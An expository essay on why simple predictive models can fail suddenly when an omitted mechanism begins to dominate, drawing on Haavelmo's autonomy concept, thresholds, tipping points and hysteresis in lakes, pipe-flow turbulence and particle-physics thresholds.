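# Why simple models can stop predicting suddenly when a new mechanism begins to operate

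## Simple models, the conditions they depend on, and what counts as sudden failure

A simple model is a rule that predicts an outcome from a few variables and omits other influences. Engineers, doctors, economists and forecasters rely on such rules because those with only two or three inputs are easy to fit and check, and some predict well for years. A rule can then stop predicting well because an omitted influence that made no difference during testing begins to affect the outcome. Sometimes the errors grow slowly enough for somebody to notice, but sometimes they appear nearly all at once. The same problem may arise with the tests that developers use to judge AI systems, because they use test scores to predict behaviour outside the test.

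Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) illustrates most of the basic ideas with a car. Someone drives the car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and good enough for driving the car at any chosen speed. But Haavelmo would not advise a person who wanted to understand cars to spend time measuring it, because the curve does not explain how the car works and may break down as soon as any working part fails or changes.

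The simple model here is the curve that predicts a car's speed from its throttle setting. Its predictive validity is how closely its predictions match the car's actual speeds. Mechanisms are the causal processes that contribute to the outcome, in this case combustion, gearing, air resistance and tyre grip.

Which mechanisms dominate depends on the conditions. On a road under standing water, tyres at low speed push the water aside and grip the surface, so the throttle curve holds roughly as before. Above a certain speed the water lifts the tyres off the road (hydroplaning), and opening the throttle further spins the wheels without moving the car any faster. By a common engineering rule, that speed in miles per hour is 10.35 times the square root of the tyre pressure in pounds per square inch, or about 57 mph (91 km/h) at a pressure of 30. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same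 mechanisms dominate. The control variable, here speed, is the quantity whose change carries a system towards or across a regime boundary, the value at which a different mechanism takes over. On real roads the boundary also depends on the depth of the water and the tread of the tyre.

A proxy is a quantity measured to stand for another quantity, the target. A typical speedometer responds to wheel rotation, and drivers read it as the car's speed over the ground, so wheel rotation is the proxy and road speed is the target. The two agree closely while the tyres grip. If the driven wheels spin on water, the speedometer reading can rise while the car slows down.

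### Potential and factual influence

To explain why a competent modeller might leave out something important, Haavelmo distinguishes two meanings of "influence". Suppose an outcome y depends on several factors, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The potential influence of a factor is how much y would change if that factor moved by a given amount while the others stayed fixed. It is a property of f alone. The factual influence of a factor is how much of the variation in y its own movements account for in a particular set of observations. Haavelmo suggests measuring factual influence by replacing the factor with the best-fitting constant and taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the original and new calculated outcomes.

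To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the car's top speed in km/h is 20 + 1.5T − 10G, where T is the throttle opening and G is the gradient of the road, both in per cent. The tester does not know this formula and makes five runs on a nearly flat test track, with the following results.

| Throttle (%) | Gradient (%) | Top speed (km/h) | Predicted from throttle alone (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
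| 20 | +0.1 | 49 | 50 |
| 40 | −0.1 | 81 | 80 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 110 | 110 |
| 80 | −0.1 | 141 | 140 |
| 100 | +0.1 | 169 | 170 |

Fitting a straight line to throttle and speed gives exactly 20 + 1.5T, with no error above 1 km/h. The root-mean-square factual influence over the five runs is about 42 km/h for the throttle and about 0.9 km/h for the gradient. If the stopwatch is accurate only to about 2 km/h, the gradient's effect is lost in the noise, and a modeller following ordinary good practice would drop it. When the car later climbs a 5% hill at 60% throttle, the fitted line predicts 110 km/h, but the actual speed is 60 km/h.

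Nothing about the car changed between the track and the hill. The potential influence of the gradient was 10 km/h per point all along, and the tests left it almost no chance to appear. The reverse also happens: a factor with a small potential influence can dominate a data set because it moved a great deal. *Haavelmo's Epistemology for an Inexact Science* is one later reading of the distinction; 

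that 2014 article makes the potential influences, and not the factual ones, the test of whether a regression equation represents a law.

A model with few variables can therefore fit well either because the omitted factors have little effect, even when they vary a lot, or because they have strong effects but have hardly varied. Haavelmo lists both reasons, and a good fit alone does not show which one applies. He also describes a world in which simple models would be hopeless because it has a great many strong factors, each usually constant but occasionally changing a lot, so that at any time some factor is changing. A modeller in that world would at least find out quickly, because no short list of variables would fit for long. Based on his categories, I would argue that the dangerous case is one in which only one or two strong factors are holding constant, because a simple model can then fit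 well for years.

### Autonomy

Haavelmo says that the throttle curve has very little autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by his teacher Ragnar Frisch. Autonomy is the degree to which a relation keeps holding when other parts of the system change. To define it more precisely, he imagines the class of all structures that the economy (or the car) could have, and the subclass in which a given relation holds. The larger the subclass is relative to the whole class, the more autonomous the relation. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous for a car because each describes one part of it regardless of what happens in the others.

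The throttle curve scores low because it is a combination. It needs the fuel system, the engine, the gearbox, the tyres and the road all to behave as they did in the tests. Haavelmo calls such a combined relation "confluent", and holds that it is never more autonomous than any of the relations that went into it. The reasoning is that the combination holds only where all its parts hold jointly, and that set of circumstances cannot be larger than the set for any single part. If ten parts each had an independent 95% chance of staying unchanged for a year, the combination would have about a 60% chance. (Strictly, two changes could cancel out and leave the combined relation standing. The argument sets such coincidences aside.)

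His second illustration, from banking, shows how misleading a combined relation can be. In a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of interest and prices, prices rise when investment exceeds saving, and a bank rate above its equilibrium level pushes prices down. Suppose that for some years the banks respond to investment exceeding saving by starting to raise the rate to protect their own liquidity. Interest rates and prices then rise together in the records. An official who based policy on this relation would expect a rate rise to push prices up, the opposite of its actual effect. The relation also stops holding as soon as the banks abandon this practice, a problem economists now call the Lucas critique.

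Judea Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, uses modern notation to distinguish E(Y | X = x), the average of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, from E(Y | do(x)), the average of Y when somebody sets X to x. Passive records give the first, but predicting a policy's effect requires the second, and the slopes of the two may be unrelated.

A fragile relation can still be causal. Nancy Cartwright uses the example of a car's throttle in *A Case Study in Realism*. Pressing the accelerator really does make the car go faster, but only because of the way the parts of the engine happen to fit together. An experiment can establish a cause beyond doubt and still leave open where else the finding will hold.

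The philosopher James Woodward later stated the idea in general form in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000). A relation's domain of invariance is the set of changes over which it continues to hold. Changes in background conditions can disrupt a relation, and for the throttle curve Woodward lists a slope, a head wind, a different fuel mixture, and clean spark plugs. Changes to the relation's own variables can also disrupt it, as when a driver stamps on the pedal hard enough to break the pedal. So a model can leave its domain without any outside disturbance, because someone pushes its own input further than before.

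One model's domain of invariance sometimes contains another's. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the attraction between molecules and the space they take up. The van der Waals equation, which for one mole is (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, adds a constant a for the attraction and b for the molecules' size. It holds wherever the ideal gas law holds and in some conditions where that law fails. At low density, both effects are present but negligible, so the ideal gas law works there.

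### What counts as sudden

In this report, a model fails suddenly when its error grows from tolerable to intolerable over a change in the control variable that is small compared with the range in which people had tested the model. Whether a failure counts as sudden therefore depends on the error tolerance, the tested range and the choice of control variable.

The flooded road shows how the tolerance affects whether a failure counts as sudden. On level ground, the formula above predicts a speed of 91 km/h at about 47% throttle. If the car cannot go faster than that on the water, the prediction keeps rising by 1.5 km/h for each further percentage point of throttle while the car's speed stays the same. If the tests covered the 40 points below this boundary, the error reaches 3 km/h after 2 more points, a twentieth of the tested range, and 30 km/h after 20 points, half the range. Someone who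 can tolerate an error of only 3 km/h would call this failure sudden, but someone who can tolerate 30 km/h would not. A rule that predicts how sharply the car turns from the angle of the steering wheel does much worse at the same boundary, because a car that has lost contact with the road hardly turns at all. How steeply the error grows depends on the mathematical form of the omitted influence.

Suddenness in this sense is also different from speed in time. The error grows evenly with the gradient, by 10 km/h for each percentage point, but a driver who turns from a flat road onto the 5% hill sees the full 50 km/h error within seconds. Conversely, a control variable that changes slowly may take years to cross a very sharp boundary.

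Several ordinary kinds of error can look like sudden failure, or hide it:

- Random error scatters around the prediction. Gusts of wind make the car a little faster on one run and slower on the next, and the average over many runs stays close to the curve.
- Slow drift accumulates. A clogging air filter might cost the car 1 km/h a month at every throttle setting, and refitting the curve now and then deals with it. Drift can still end in a break: a worn belt slips a little more each month and then snaps. Statisticians call the moment at which the process generating a series of data changes a change-point.
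- A wrongly estimated parameter does its damage from the first day. If the tester puts the slope at 1.6 instead of 1.5, the prediction is 2 km/h too high at 20% throttle and 10 km/h too high at full throttle. More runs on the same track would correct this, whereas they would never reveal the effect of a hill.
- An instrument at the top of its scale stops registering differences. If the dial ends at 160 km/h and the car does 170, the needle stays at 160. The throttle curve is still right, and the fault lies wholly in the reading.

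### Why a good record does not settle the matter

A relation is autonomous only relative to some class of changes. A friction coefficient measured on dry tarmac still holds whatever a mechanic does to the engine, but it is useless on standing water. Haavelmo accepts that any system of basic relations might follow from a more basic one. Woodward adds that one relation can be ranked above another when its domain of invariance contains the other's, but that in many pairs neither domain contains the other. He believes relations can also be compared by whether they hold under the changes that a given field treats as especially important, which differ from one science to the next.

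The form of an equation does not show whether it is autonomous. Haavelmo constructs two models of credit that produce equations of exactly the same form. In one, the equation gives the effect of any interest policy the banks might choose. In the other, it holds only because every quantity happens to follow a straight trend, and it no longer has a basis once a policy disturbs the trend. Haavelmo concludes that no formal method can tell the two apart, and that finding autonomous relations is "an art" that takes factual knowledge and intuition.

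Economists have since disagreed about how much of that art requires a theory of the mechanism. On Cartwright's account, the Cowles Commission, the research group that built on Haavelmo's work after the war, thought that reliable control required understanding the fundamental relations. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard wanted a more direct route to control, which was to look for causal relations that stay stable when other things change, even if no one can fully explain the underlying structure. Pearl defends the structural side and argues that if a policy has side effects, the person asking must include them in the question put to the model. His logic is fair, but this helps only with side effects that somebody has thought of.

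Past accuracy is still evidence of how well a model handles the kinds of changes that occurred while the record was building up. If the five test runs had included gradients of 3% instead of 0.1%, the throttle rule would have been wrong by 30 km/h on four of them, and the tester would have known immediately that the rule was missing something. A hundred more runs on the flat track would make the estimate of the rule's slope of 1.5 more precise, but the error on the hill would still be 50 km/h.

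## Why some models fail suddenly and others gradually

In the car example, the error from omitting the gradient grew by 10 km/h for each percentage point of slope. Other omitted mechanisms have almost no effect across the tested range and then dominate the outcome a short way beyond it. The difference depends largely on how the mechanism enters the equation for the outcome. The mechanism may be an added term that grows as a power of the control variable, an effect that begins only at a threshold, a second process that becomes slower than the first, or a loss of stability.

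### An added term that grows as a power

Suppose the simple model is y = ax and the true relation is y = ax + bxⁿ, where x is the control variable, a and b are positive, and n is greater than 1. The true curve runs along the model's straight line at small x and then bends smoothly upwards. Water seeping through sand is an example. In Darcy's law, the pressure gradient is proportional to the flow speed. *From creeping to inertial flow in porous media* (2012) explains that the water's inertia matters at higher speeds. Forchheimer's law accounts for this by adding a term proportional to the square of the speed.

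The omitted term's share of the outcome is s = bxⁿ/(ax + bxⁿ), which is also the simple model's error as a fraction of the true value. Dividing this share by the remainder gives s/(1 − s) = (b/a)xⁿ⁻¹. The left side is 1/9 when the share is 10% and 9 when it is 90%, so between the two xⁿ⁻¹ must grow by a factor of 81, and x by a factor of 81^(1/(n−1)). The constants a and b determine where the change happens, but they cancel out of this factor and so don't affect how wide the change is.

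| n | Factor by which x grows while the share rises from 10% to 90% | Increase in x while the share rises from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 800% |
| 3 | 9 | 200% |
| 5 | 3 | 73% |
| 11 | 1.55 | 25% |

The last column shows when the model becomes unusable for someone who tested it from zero up to the point where its error reached 10%, and who cannot accept an error of 50%. If n is 2, this happens at nine times the highest value tested, but if n is 11, it happens at only 1.25 times that value, which most people would call sudden.

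Biochemists use the same curve to describe how a protein responds to a signal. They call it the Hill function, a name that comes from work on how oxygen binds to haemoglobin. Its exponent, the Hill coefficient, corresponds to n − 1 here. *Effect of magnitude and variability of energy of activation* gives the coefficient as ln 81 divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the doses that produce 90% and 10% of the full response, which is the formula above rearranged. For a coefficient of 1, Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen (2013) give this ratio as 81 in *Ultrasensitive response motifs*. At a high coefficient, the response to a weak signal is so small that the curve looks like a threshold, as *Input-output relations in biological systems* points out, although the equation has no threshold in it.

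Flow through porous rock is an example of the gradual failure that a low exponent produces. *A Criterion for Non-Darcy Flow in Porous Media* recommends judging the departure from Darcy's law by the ratio of the added pressure drop to the viscous one. It puts the boundary at 0.11, the 1/9 in the derivation, where the added drop is 10% of the total. The experiments passed nitrogen through sandstone and limestone at flow rates covering four orders of magnitude. With a squared term, the added drop's share takes nearly two of those orders of magnitude to rise from 10% to 90%.

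A change this gradual has no obvious boundary. Researchers usually locate it by the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. *Inertia onset in disordered porous media flow* (2024) cites one experiment that found the transition between 1 and 10 and another study that put it at 0.37. Some of this spread comes from differences in pore shape, and some probably comes from different views of how large a departure counts. The correction for inertia also changes form, since it is first proportional to the cube of the speed, and the squared term dominates at higher speeds. *Inertial Effects on Fluid Flow through Disordered Porous Media* contrasts this gradual transition with flow in pipes, which becomes turbulent suddenly at a critical Reynolds number.

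### A threshold

Some mechanisms contribute nothing until x reaches a certain value c. The simplest formula is y = ax + b·max(0, x − c), where the last part is zero below c and grows in proportion to the distance above it. The curve is a straight line of slope a up to c, and a steeper one of slope a + b after it. Mayflies in streams come close to this pattern, with the sign reversed. Their numbers fall abruptly once hard surfaces such as roads and roofs cover more than about 10% of the catchment, according to data reanalysed in *Detecting Thresholds of Ecological Change in the Anthropocene* (Spake, Barajas-Barbosa and colleagues, 2022).

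A threshold and a steep power term can look the same on a chart, but a sufficiently good instrument could detect the power term while it is still small. If n is 11, the omitted term makes up about 0.1% of the outcome at half the value of x where the two terms are equal. Below a true threshold, the new mechanism has no effect, so even perfect measurements would give no information about b or c.

The size of the failure depends on b. Far above the threshold, the omitted share of the outcome approaches b/(a + b), so if b equals a, the simple model never misses more than half of the outcome. A mechanism may also start at full strength. The omitted term above the threshold is then a constant b instead of b·max(0, x − c), and the outcome jumps at the threshold.

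Noise can make a real threshold look like a gradual change. Spake and colleagues generated artificial data from a relation with an abrupt change and fitted a straight line, a smooth curve and a line with a break, repeating this 100 times for each combination of sample size and sampling error. The broken line, the correct model, fitted best only when the sampling error was low. The smooth curve fitted best for most of the other combinations. A smooth curve fitting best is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying change is gradual.

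Adding up many units can hide thresholds too. In the stream data, the total number of invertebrates hardly responded to building, because other species increased while the mayflies declined. Even when every unit responds in the same direction, the total will change gradually if their thresholds differ. For example, a lake with a sloping bed loses its plants from the deepest parts first, so the total area of vegetation shrinks gradually.

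### A change in the slower step

If an outcome needs two processes and each limits it separately, the slower one sets the rate. Then y = min(ax, c), where ax is the limit set by the first process and c is the limit set by the second. The curve rises with slope a until x = c/a, then abruptly becomes flat. In a lake, algae increase with phosphorus until nitrogen runs short. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, give nitrogen shortage as a possible reason why some lakes have less algae than their phosphorus would suggest.

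The flooded road in the previous section had this form, because the throttle set the car's speed up to the boundary and the water set it beyond that. A choice between two strategies has a similar corner, but it follows the larger of two values instead of the smaller. When an optimiser that always takes the better strategy switches from one to the other, its score shows only a kink, although its behaviour changes completely.

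The corner is sharp only if the two processes run side by side. In a café with one person at the till and another at the coffee machine, the slower of the two decides how many customers the café serves in an hour. If one person does both jobs for each customer in turn, the time per customer, 1/y, is the till time, 1/(ax), plus the coffee time, 1/c, so y = c·ax/(ax + c). This is the Hill curve with a coefficient of 1. It has no corner, and the till work must become 81 times faster to take the café from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Someone who knows both processes but not how they combine cannot tell whether the old rule will fail gradually or at a definite point.

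Knowing the threshold for one part of a system may not be enough to predict how the whole behaves. *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution* reviews thresholds that depend on the ratio between nutrients and finds that they can behave counter-intuitively when ecologists apply them across levels, such as from a single organism to a community.

### Loss of stability

In the formulas so far, each value of the control variable gives one outcome. Some systems instead settle into a state that can disappear. The standard equation for this is dx/dt = μ − x², where x now stands for the state of the system, t for time and μ for the control variable. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses the same equation with the sign of x changed.

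If x changes at the rate μ − x², it stops changing where x² = μ, so for positive μ it can rest at √μ or −√μ. The state at √μ is stable because x falls when it is slightly above √μ and rises when it is slightly below. The state at −√μ is unstable because any small disturbance grows. As μ falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.01, the stable state moves from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. At μ = 0 it meets the unstable state, and for negative μ neither exists. The rate of change is then negative everywhere, and x falls until some mechanism outside the equation stops it. Plotted against μ, the two states form a sideways parabola, and mathematicians call the point where they meet a fold. The classic example is a shallow lake that turns from clear to murky as nutrients accumulate.

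A small disturbance near the stable state dies away at the rate 2√μ, which shrinks as the fold approaches. Some early-warning methods rely on this slowing. The system can also escape before μ reaches zero if a push carries it past the unstable state, which is 2√μ away. The push must exceed 2 units when μ is 1, but only 0.2 when μ is 0.01. Ashwin and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping.

They also describe rate-dependent tipping, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Suppose the pattern of resting states moves upwards at a steady speed r. Measured from the moving pattern, the equation becomes dx/dt = (μ − r) − x². A stable state now exists only if μ is greater than r, so a fast enough drift removes it even though μ stays constant. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) reports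 such early shifts in ecological systems whose species are evolving, and finds that high variation in the species' traits could prevent them. Even a correct estimate of the boundary from slow experiments may therefore be too optimistic when conditions change quickly.

A system can change slowly even after μ crosses a sharp boundary. If μ stops at a small negative value, the system takes about π/√|μ| time units to pass the place where the stable state used to be, or roughly 31 units at μ = −0.01 and 3 at μ = −1. During the longer passage, the old model may still look approximately right even though the system has no state to settle in.

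### Hysteresis

Raising μ above zero again restores the stable state, but the system may not return to it. If x has already fallen below −√μ, its rate of change is still negative, so it keeps moving away. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. A system with hysteresis leaves a state at one value of the control variable and returns to it at another.

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) gives a minimal model that includes the state the system falls into. For a lake, x is the amount of nutrient in the algae, which make the water murky. It changes at the rate a − bx + r·f(x), where a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which they leave the water, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. The function f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ) is a Hill function that rises around the level h, and p determines how steeply.

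A simple model of the lake would leave out the recycling and predict x = a/b. The following figures use b = r = h = 1 and p = 8, chosen only for illustration.

| Inflow a | Prediction without recycling | Actual state, inflow rising | Actual state, inflow falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

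As the inflow rises, the simple model is accurate to two decimal places at 0.50 and wrong by 0.06 at 0.65. The clear state vanishes at about 0.66, and at 0.70 the error is 0.98. Lowering the inflow to 0.50 does not restore the clear state, because the murky state persists until the inflow drops below about 0.39. Between 0.39 and 0.66, the state depends on past inflow as well as current inflow, so a model that takes only the current inflow as input cannot be right for both states.

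Scheffer and colleagues show that the lake can have two stable states only if the steepest slope of r·f(x) exceeds b. With p = 2 and the other values unchanged, the steepest slope is about 0.65, less than b = 1, so the lake has only one stable state at each inflow and changes smoothly.

The hysteresis occurs because each state maintains the conditions it needs. Submerged plants keep the water clear, partly by holding the sediment down and sheltering the small animals that graze on algae, and clear water lets the plants grow. Once the plants have gone, fish eat the grazers and stir up the mud. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, the plants disappeared as phosphorus rose in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the chart that Scheffer and colleagues reproduce shows them returning only at much lower concentrations. Temporarily removing many of the fish can make such a lake clear again if the nutrient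 level is not too high. This works by pushing the state across the unstable point without changing the control variable.

Other ecologists now dispute how far the theory applies even to shallow lakes. Davidson and colleagues examined 902 of them in Denmark and the United States. They simulated data with and without alternative states and found that averaging over several years should make two states easier to see. In the real lakes, averaging instead revealed a single, roughly straight relation between nutrients and chlorophyll, the usual measure of algae. Among the 99 lakes in the five-year comparison, phosphorus explained 83% of the variance in the five-year averages and 70% in single years. This is strong evidence that shallow lakes don't normally have two separate levels of algae. It is weaker evidence about plants, which the Lake Veluwe chart tracks, and comparing lakes does not show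 how any one lake changes as its nutrients rise and fall.

### What each kind of change does to a forecast

The flooded road, the stream and the lake all involve a boundary, but crossing a boundary can make the outcome jump, change its slope or only change which variables matter. Suppose a model predicts y = 2x and has been right up to x = 10. If the outcome jumps by 5 at that point, every later forecast is wrong by 5. If the slope instead drops from 2 to 1, the forecast is wrong by only 1 at x = 11 and by 5 at x = 15. A change in slope therefore leaves short-range forecasts usable for a while and gives an attentive user time to notice, whereas a jump produces its full error immediately. A jump that leaves the slope unchanged is easy to correct, though, because adding 5 to every later prediction is enough.

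A change in which variables matter may not change the curve. Suppose farm runoff brings phosphorus and nitrogen into a lake in fixed proportions, and at some point nitrogen becomes the limiting nutrient. Algae will still increase in step with phosphorus, so forecasts based on phosphorus will stay accurate. But a modest cut in phosphorus alone would no longer affect the algae. The failure appears only when someone uses the model to choose an action, as with the interest rates in Haavelmo's banking example.

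It can therefore make sense to define regimes by what causes the outcome. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this for gas flow in porous materials. The traditional scheme divided the flow by the shape of the curve, into a range before Darcy's straight line and a range after it. Theirs has slip, Darcy, inertia and turbulence regimes.

### How the axis and the sampling affect suddenness

Ecologists use "abrupt" for changes that are fast in time and for changes that are fast relative to whatever drives them. Turner, Calder and colleagues (2020) use both senses in *Climate change, ecosystems and abrupt change*, as do Spake and colleagues. Some climate scientists consider only time. *A Review of Abrupt Permafrost Thaw*, for example, quotes a definition that requires a large change in less than 30 years. How fast a change is in time depends partly on how fast the control variable moves, as with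 the car that turned onto the hill.

Large steps in the control variable can also make a smooth relation look sudden. Suppose y = x + x³ and an engineer raises x tenfold from one test to the next, from 0.1 to 1 to 10. The cubic term makes up 1% of y in the first test, 50% in the second and 99% in the third, so a model without that term is nearly exact in the first test and misses half of y in the second. An engineer who raised x by 25% at a time would have about twenty readings between the first test and the last, and would see the error grow gradually. When nobody can choose the step size, for instance because each new generation of a product is much larger than the last, a gradual mechanism can do as much damage as a sudden one.

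Spake and colleagues cite work showing that evenly spaced tests can put a real break in the wrong place if too few of the tests fall near it. Whether a break appears at all can also depend on the size of the sampling unit. In one study of birds in African agroforestry, the number of species counted over whole sampling blocks fell once forest cover dropped below 42%, but counts at smaller sampling points showed no such threshold.

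The scale of a chart can also remove or create a break. After a dam in Venezuela turned hilltops into islands, the density of leaf-cutter ants and of tree seedlings changed abruptly on islands smaller than about one hectare. When Spake and colleagues plotted the same data on logarithmic scales, the trend was a straight line. They suspect that using logarithms is one reason some large surveys find few thresholds. Conversely, y = ax + bxⁿ is a smooth curve on ordinary axes, but on logarithmic axes covering a wide enough range it looks like two straight lines, with slopes 1 and n, that meet at a corner.

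Whether to judge suddenness on an ordinary or a logarithmic axis depends on how the control variable is expected to grow. An ordinary axis is appropriate if the variable is expected to grow by a fixed amount each year, and a logarithmic one if it is expected to double each year.

Pass-or-fail scores exaggerate suddenness in a different way. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, and candidates' marks scatter around the class average with a standard deviation of 5. If better teaching steadily raises the average from 55 to 65, the proportion who pass rises from about 16% to about 84%. Researchers disagree about how many of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from this type of scoring.

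A pass-or-fail score can still be the right one for a decision. People who live behind a flood bank care whether the river comes over the top, and a river 10 cm below it does them no harm. But a record of years without floods gives them little warning, whereas a record of the river's height might show that the water has been rising all along.

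## Cases from physics

Physicists can often measure both a model's error and the mechanism behind it, so cases from physics show more clearly than most how models fail. Newtonian mechanics, the standard example of a superseded model, fails gradually, with no boundary. It is a useful comparison for five failures that people often describe as sudden.

### Newtonian mechanics

In Newton's mechanics, momentum is mass times velocity, p = mv. In special relativity it is p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Newton's value is too low by the fraction 1 − √(1 − v²/c²), which is close to v²/(2c²) at low speeds.

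| Speed as a share of c | Error in Newton's momentum |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (the Earth in its orbit) | 5 parts in a billion |
| 1% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 56% |

The error in Newton's formula stays within 1% up to about 14% of the speed of light (c) and within 10% up to about 44%, so the speed has to triple for the error to grow tenfold. Very close to c, the error climbs quickly, from 50% at 0.87c to 90% at 0.995c, but this is partly because it is plotted against speed. A particle's total energy rises fivefold over the same range, and people who run particle accelerators usually think in terms of energy.

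Careful measurement revealed an error in Newton's theory far inside the range where it works well. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth of a turn per orbit, but it adds up to 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers knew about it for 56 years before Einstein explained it with general relativity in 1915.

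### Pipe flow

Friction lowers the pressure of water as it flows through a pipe. For a pipe of length L and diameter D, the pressure drop is f·(L/D)·ρv²/2, where ρ is the water's density, v is its average speed and f is the friction factor. While the flow is laminar (the water moves in smooth layers), f = 64/Re. The control variable is the Reynolds number, Re, which for a pipe is vD divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. Water at room temperature in a 2 cm pipe reaches a Reynolds number of 2,000 at about 10 cm per second.

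The laminar formula follows exactly from the equations of fluid motion and agrees with the measurements that Gotthilf Hagen and Jean Poiseuille made in narrow tubes around 1840. In turbulent flow, however, eddies carry momentum to the wall, and friction is much higher. For smooth pipes at moderate Reynolds numbers, engineers use Heinrich Blasius's empirical formula, f = 0.316/Re^0.25. At Re = 4,000, the laminar formula gives 0.016 and the Blasius formula gives 0.040, so an engineer using the laminar formula would provide only 40% of the pressure needed. The error begins with a jump and then grows with speed. The turbulent value is about 1.5 times the laminar one at Re = 2,040, 5 times at 10,000 and 28 times at 100,000.

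The Reynolds number at which the jump happens is harder to specify, and *Transition to turbulence in shear flows* (2018) notes that the literature contains a variety of "critical" values. Part of the reason is that laminar flow becomes turbulent only if a disturbance is large enough. According to *Self-Replication of Turbulent Puffs* (2025), laminar flow is stable against very small disturbances up to a Reynolds number of at least 10 million, and perhaps without limit. *Deterministic and stochastic aspects of the transition to turbulence* (2014) cites experiments in which the minimum disturbance shrinks in proportion to 1/Re, so the disturbance needed at Re = 20,000 is a tenth as large as the one needed at 2,000. This differs from the fold described in the previous section, where the stable state disappears at a definite value. A quiet pipe with a smooth inlet can stay laminar at Reynolds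 numbers well above those at which a rough one becomes turbulent.

Turbulence also starts in patches. Just above the onset, it is confined to puffs, typically 5 to 10 pipe diameters long, separated by laminar flow. Each puff can randomly die out or split in two. As the Reynolds number rises, puffs split more often and die out less often, and the average waiting times for the two are equal at about 2,040. Below that value every puff eventually dies out, and above it turbulence can persist indefinitely. *Mechanism for turbulence proliferation in subcritical flows* (2022) describes the current view that this is a case of directed percolation, a mathematical model of something that spreads or dies out and cannot restart once it is gone.

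*The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow* (2017) puts the waiting times near this point at about 20 million advective time units, each roughly the time the water takes to travel one pipe diameter. In the 2 cm pipe, that is about 46 days, during which the puff would travel about 400 km. No ordinary pipe is long enough to show whether turbulence at 2,040 would last, so what an engineer sees near that value depends on how the water enters and how long the pipe is.

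Above the onset, the turbulent share of the pipe grows continuously but steeply. In the simplified model in *Simplifying the complexity of pipe flow* (2011), it starts from zero at a Reynolds number of about 2,046 and rises as the 0.28 power of the distance above that value. The rise is steepest at the start, so moving from 1 unit above the onset to 10 units above it less than doubles the turbulent share. Real pipes become fully turbulent at about 2,600, also without a sharp change. *An Optimal Seed Reveals the Dynamical Route to Spontaneous Splitting* (2026) places the boundary between puffs and slugs, which are turbulent stretches that keep expanding, at 2,250. It also finds that the energy needed to trigger a split follows a power law in the Reynolds number.

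Whether the laminar formula fails suddenly therefore depends on the pipe. In a very long pipe, the average friction moves from the laminar curve to the turbulent one between Reynolds numbers of about 2,040 and 2,600, a range about a quarter as wide as the one where the formula works. In a short pipe with a quiet inlet, a single knock can change the flow from laminar to turbulent. Theory did not predict either change. The derivation of 64/Re assumes laminar flow and doesn't show when that assumption fails, and the standard test for small disturbances finds no instability. Osborne Reynolds found the transition by experiment in 1883, and the figure of 2,040 comes from measuring how long turbulent puffs last.

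### Electron–positron collisions

When an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, collide and annihilate, they may produce a pair of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, or a quark and an antiquark, which turn into a spray of particles called hadrons. The ratio R is how often these collisions produce hadrons divided by how often they produce muon pairs. In the simplest quark model, summarised in Wikipedia's *R (cross section ratio)*, R = 3ΣQ², where Q is a quark's electric charge and the sum covers every type of quark light enough to be produced. The 3 is there because each type comes in three "colours".

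At low energies the collision can produce only up, down and strange quarks, with charges of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The squares of these charges add up to 2/3, and R is three times that sum, so R = 2. Charm quarks have a charge of 2/3 and raise R by 3 × 4/9 = 4/3, to 10/3. Bottom quarks have a charge of −1/3 and raise it by 1/3, to 11/3. A physicist who knew only the three light quarks would predict a value 40% too low above the charm threshold. Leaving out only the bottom quark makes the prediction about 9% too low, which would not count as a failure with a tolerance of 10%.

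The boundaries exist because energy is conserved. A collision cannot produce a pair of charmed particles unless its energy covers their combined mass, which is about 3.7 GeV for the lightest pair (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). For bottom quarks, the figure is about 10.6 GeV. The new mechanism starts at nearly full strength at each threshold.

Measured values of R do not follow the formula's clean steps. Particle Data Group's *R in Light-Flavor, Charm, and Beauty Threshold Regions* (2020) shows several peaks near each step. One group runs from the J/ψ at about 3.1 GeV to the ψ(4415), and the next from the Υ(1S) at about 9.5 GeV to the Υ(4S). At these energies the quark and antiquark form a short-lived bound state, and R can rise far above the simple prediction. The J/ψ peak is so narrow that a scan at widely spaced energies can miss it. Away from the peaks, the strong force still raises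 R by several per cent, and Particle Data Group's *Plots of Cross Sections and Related Quantities* (2022) shows a corrected curve next to the simple one. The same plots show another huge peak near 91 GeV, where annihilation through the Z boson dominates. This is a different kind of new mechanism, and counting more quarks would not account for it.

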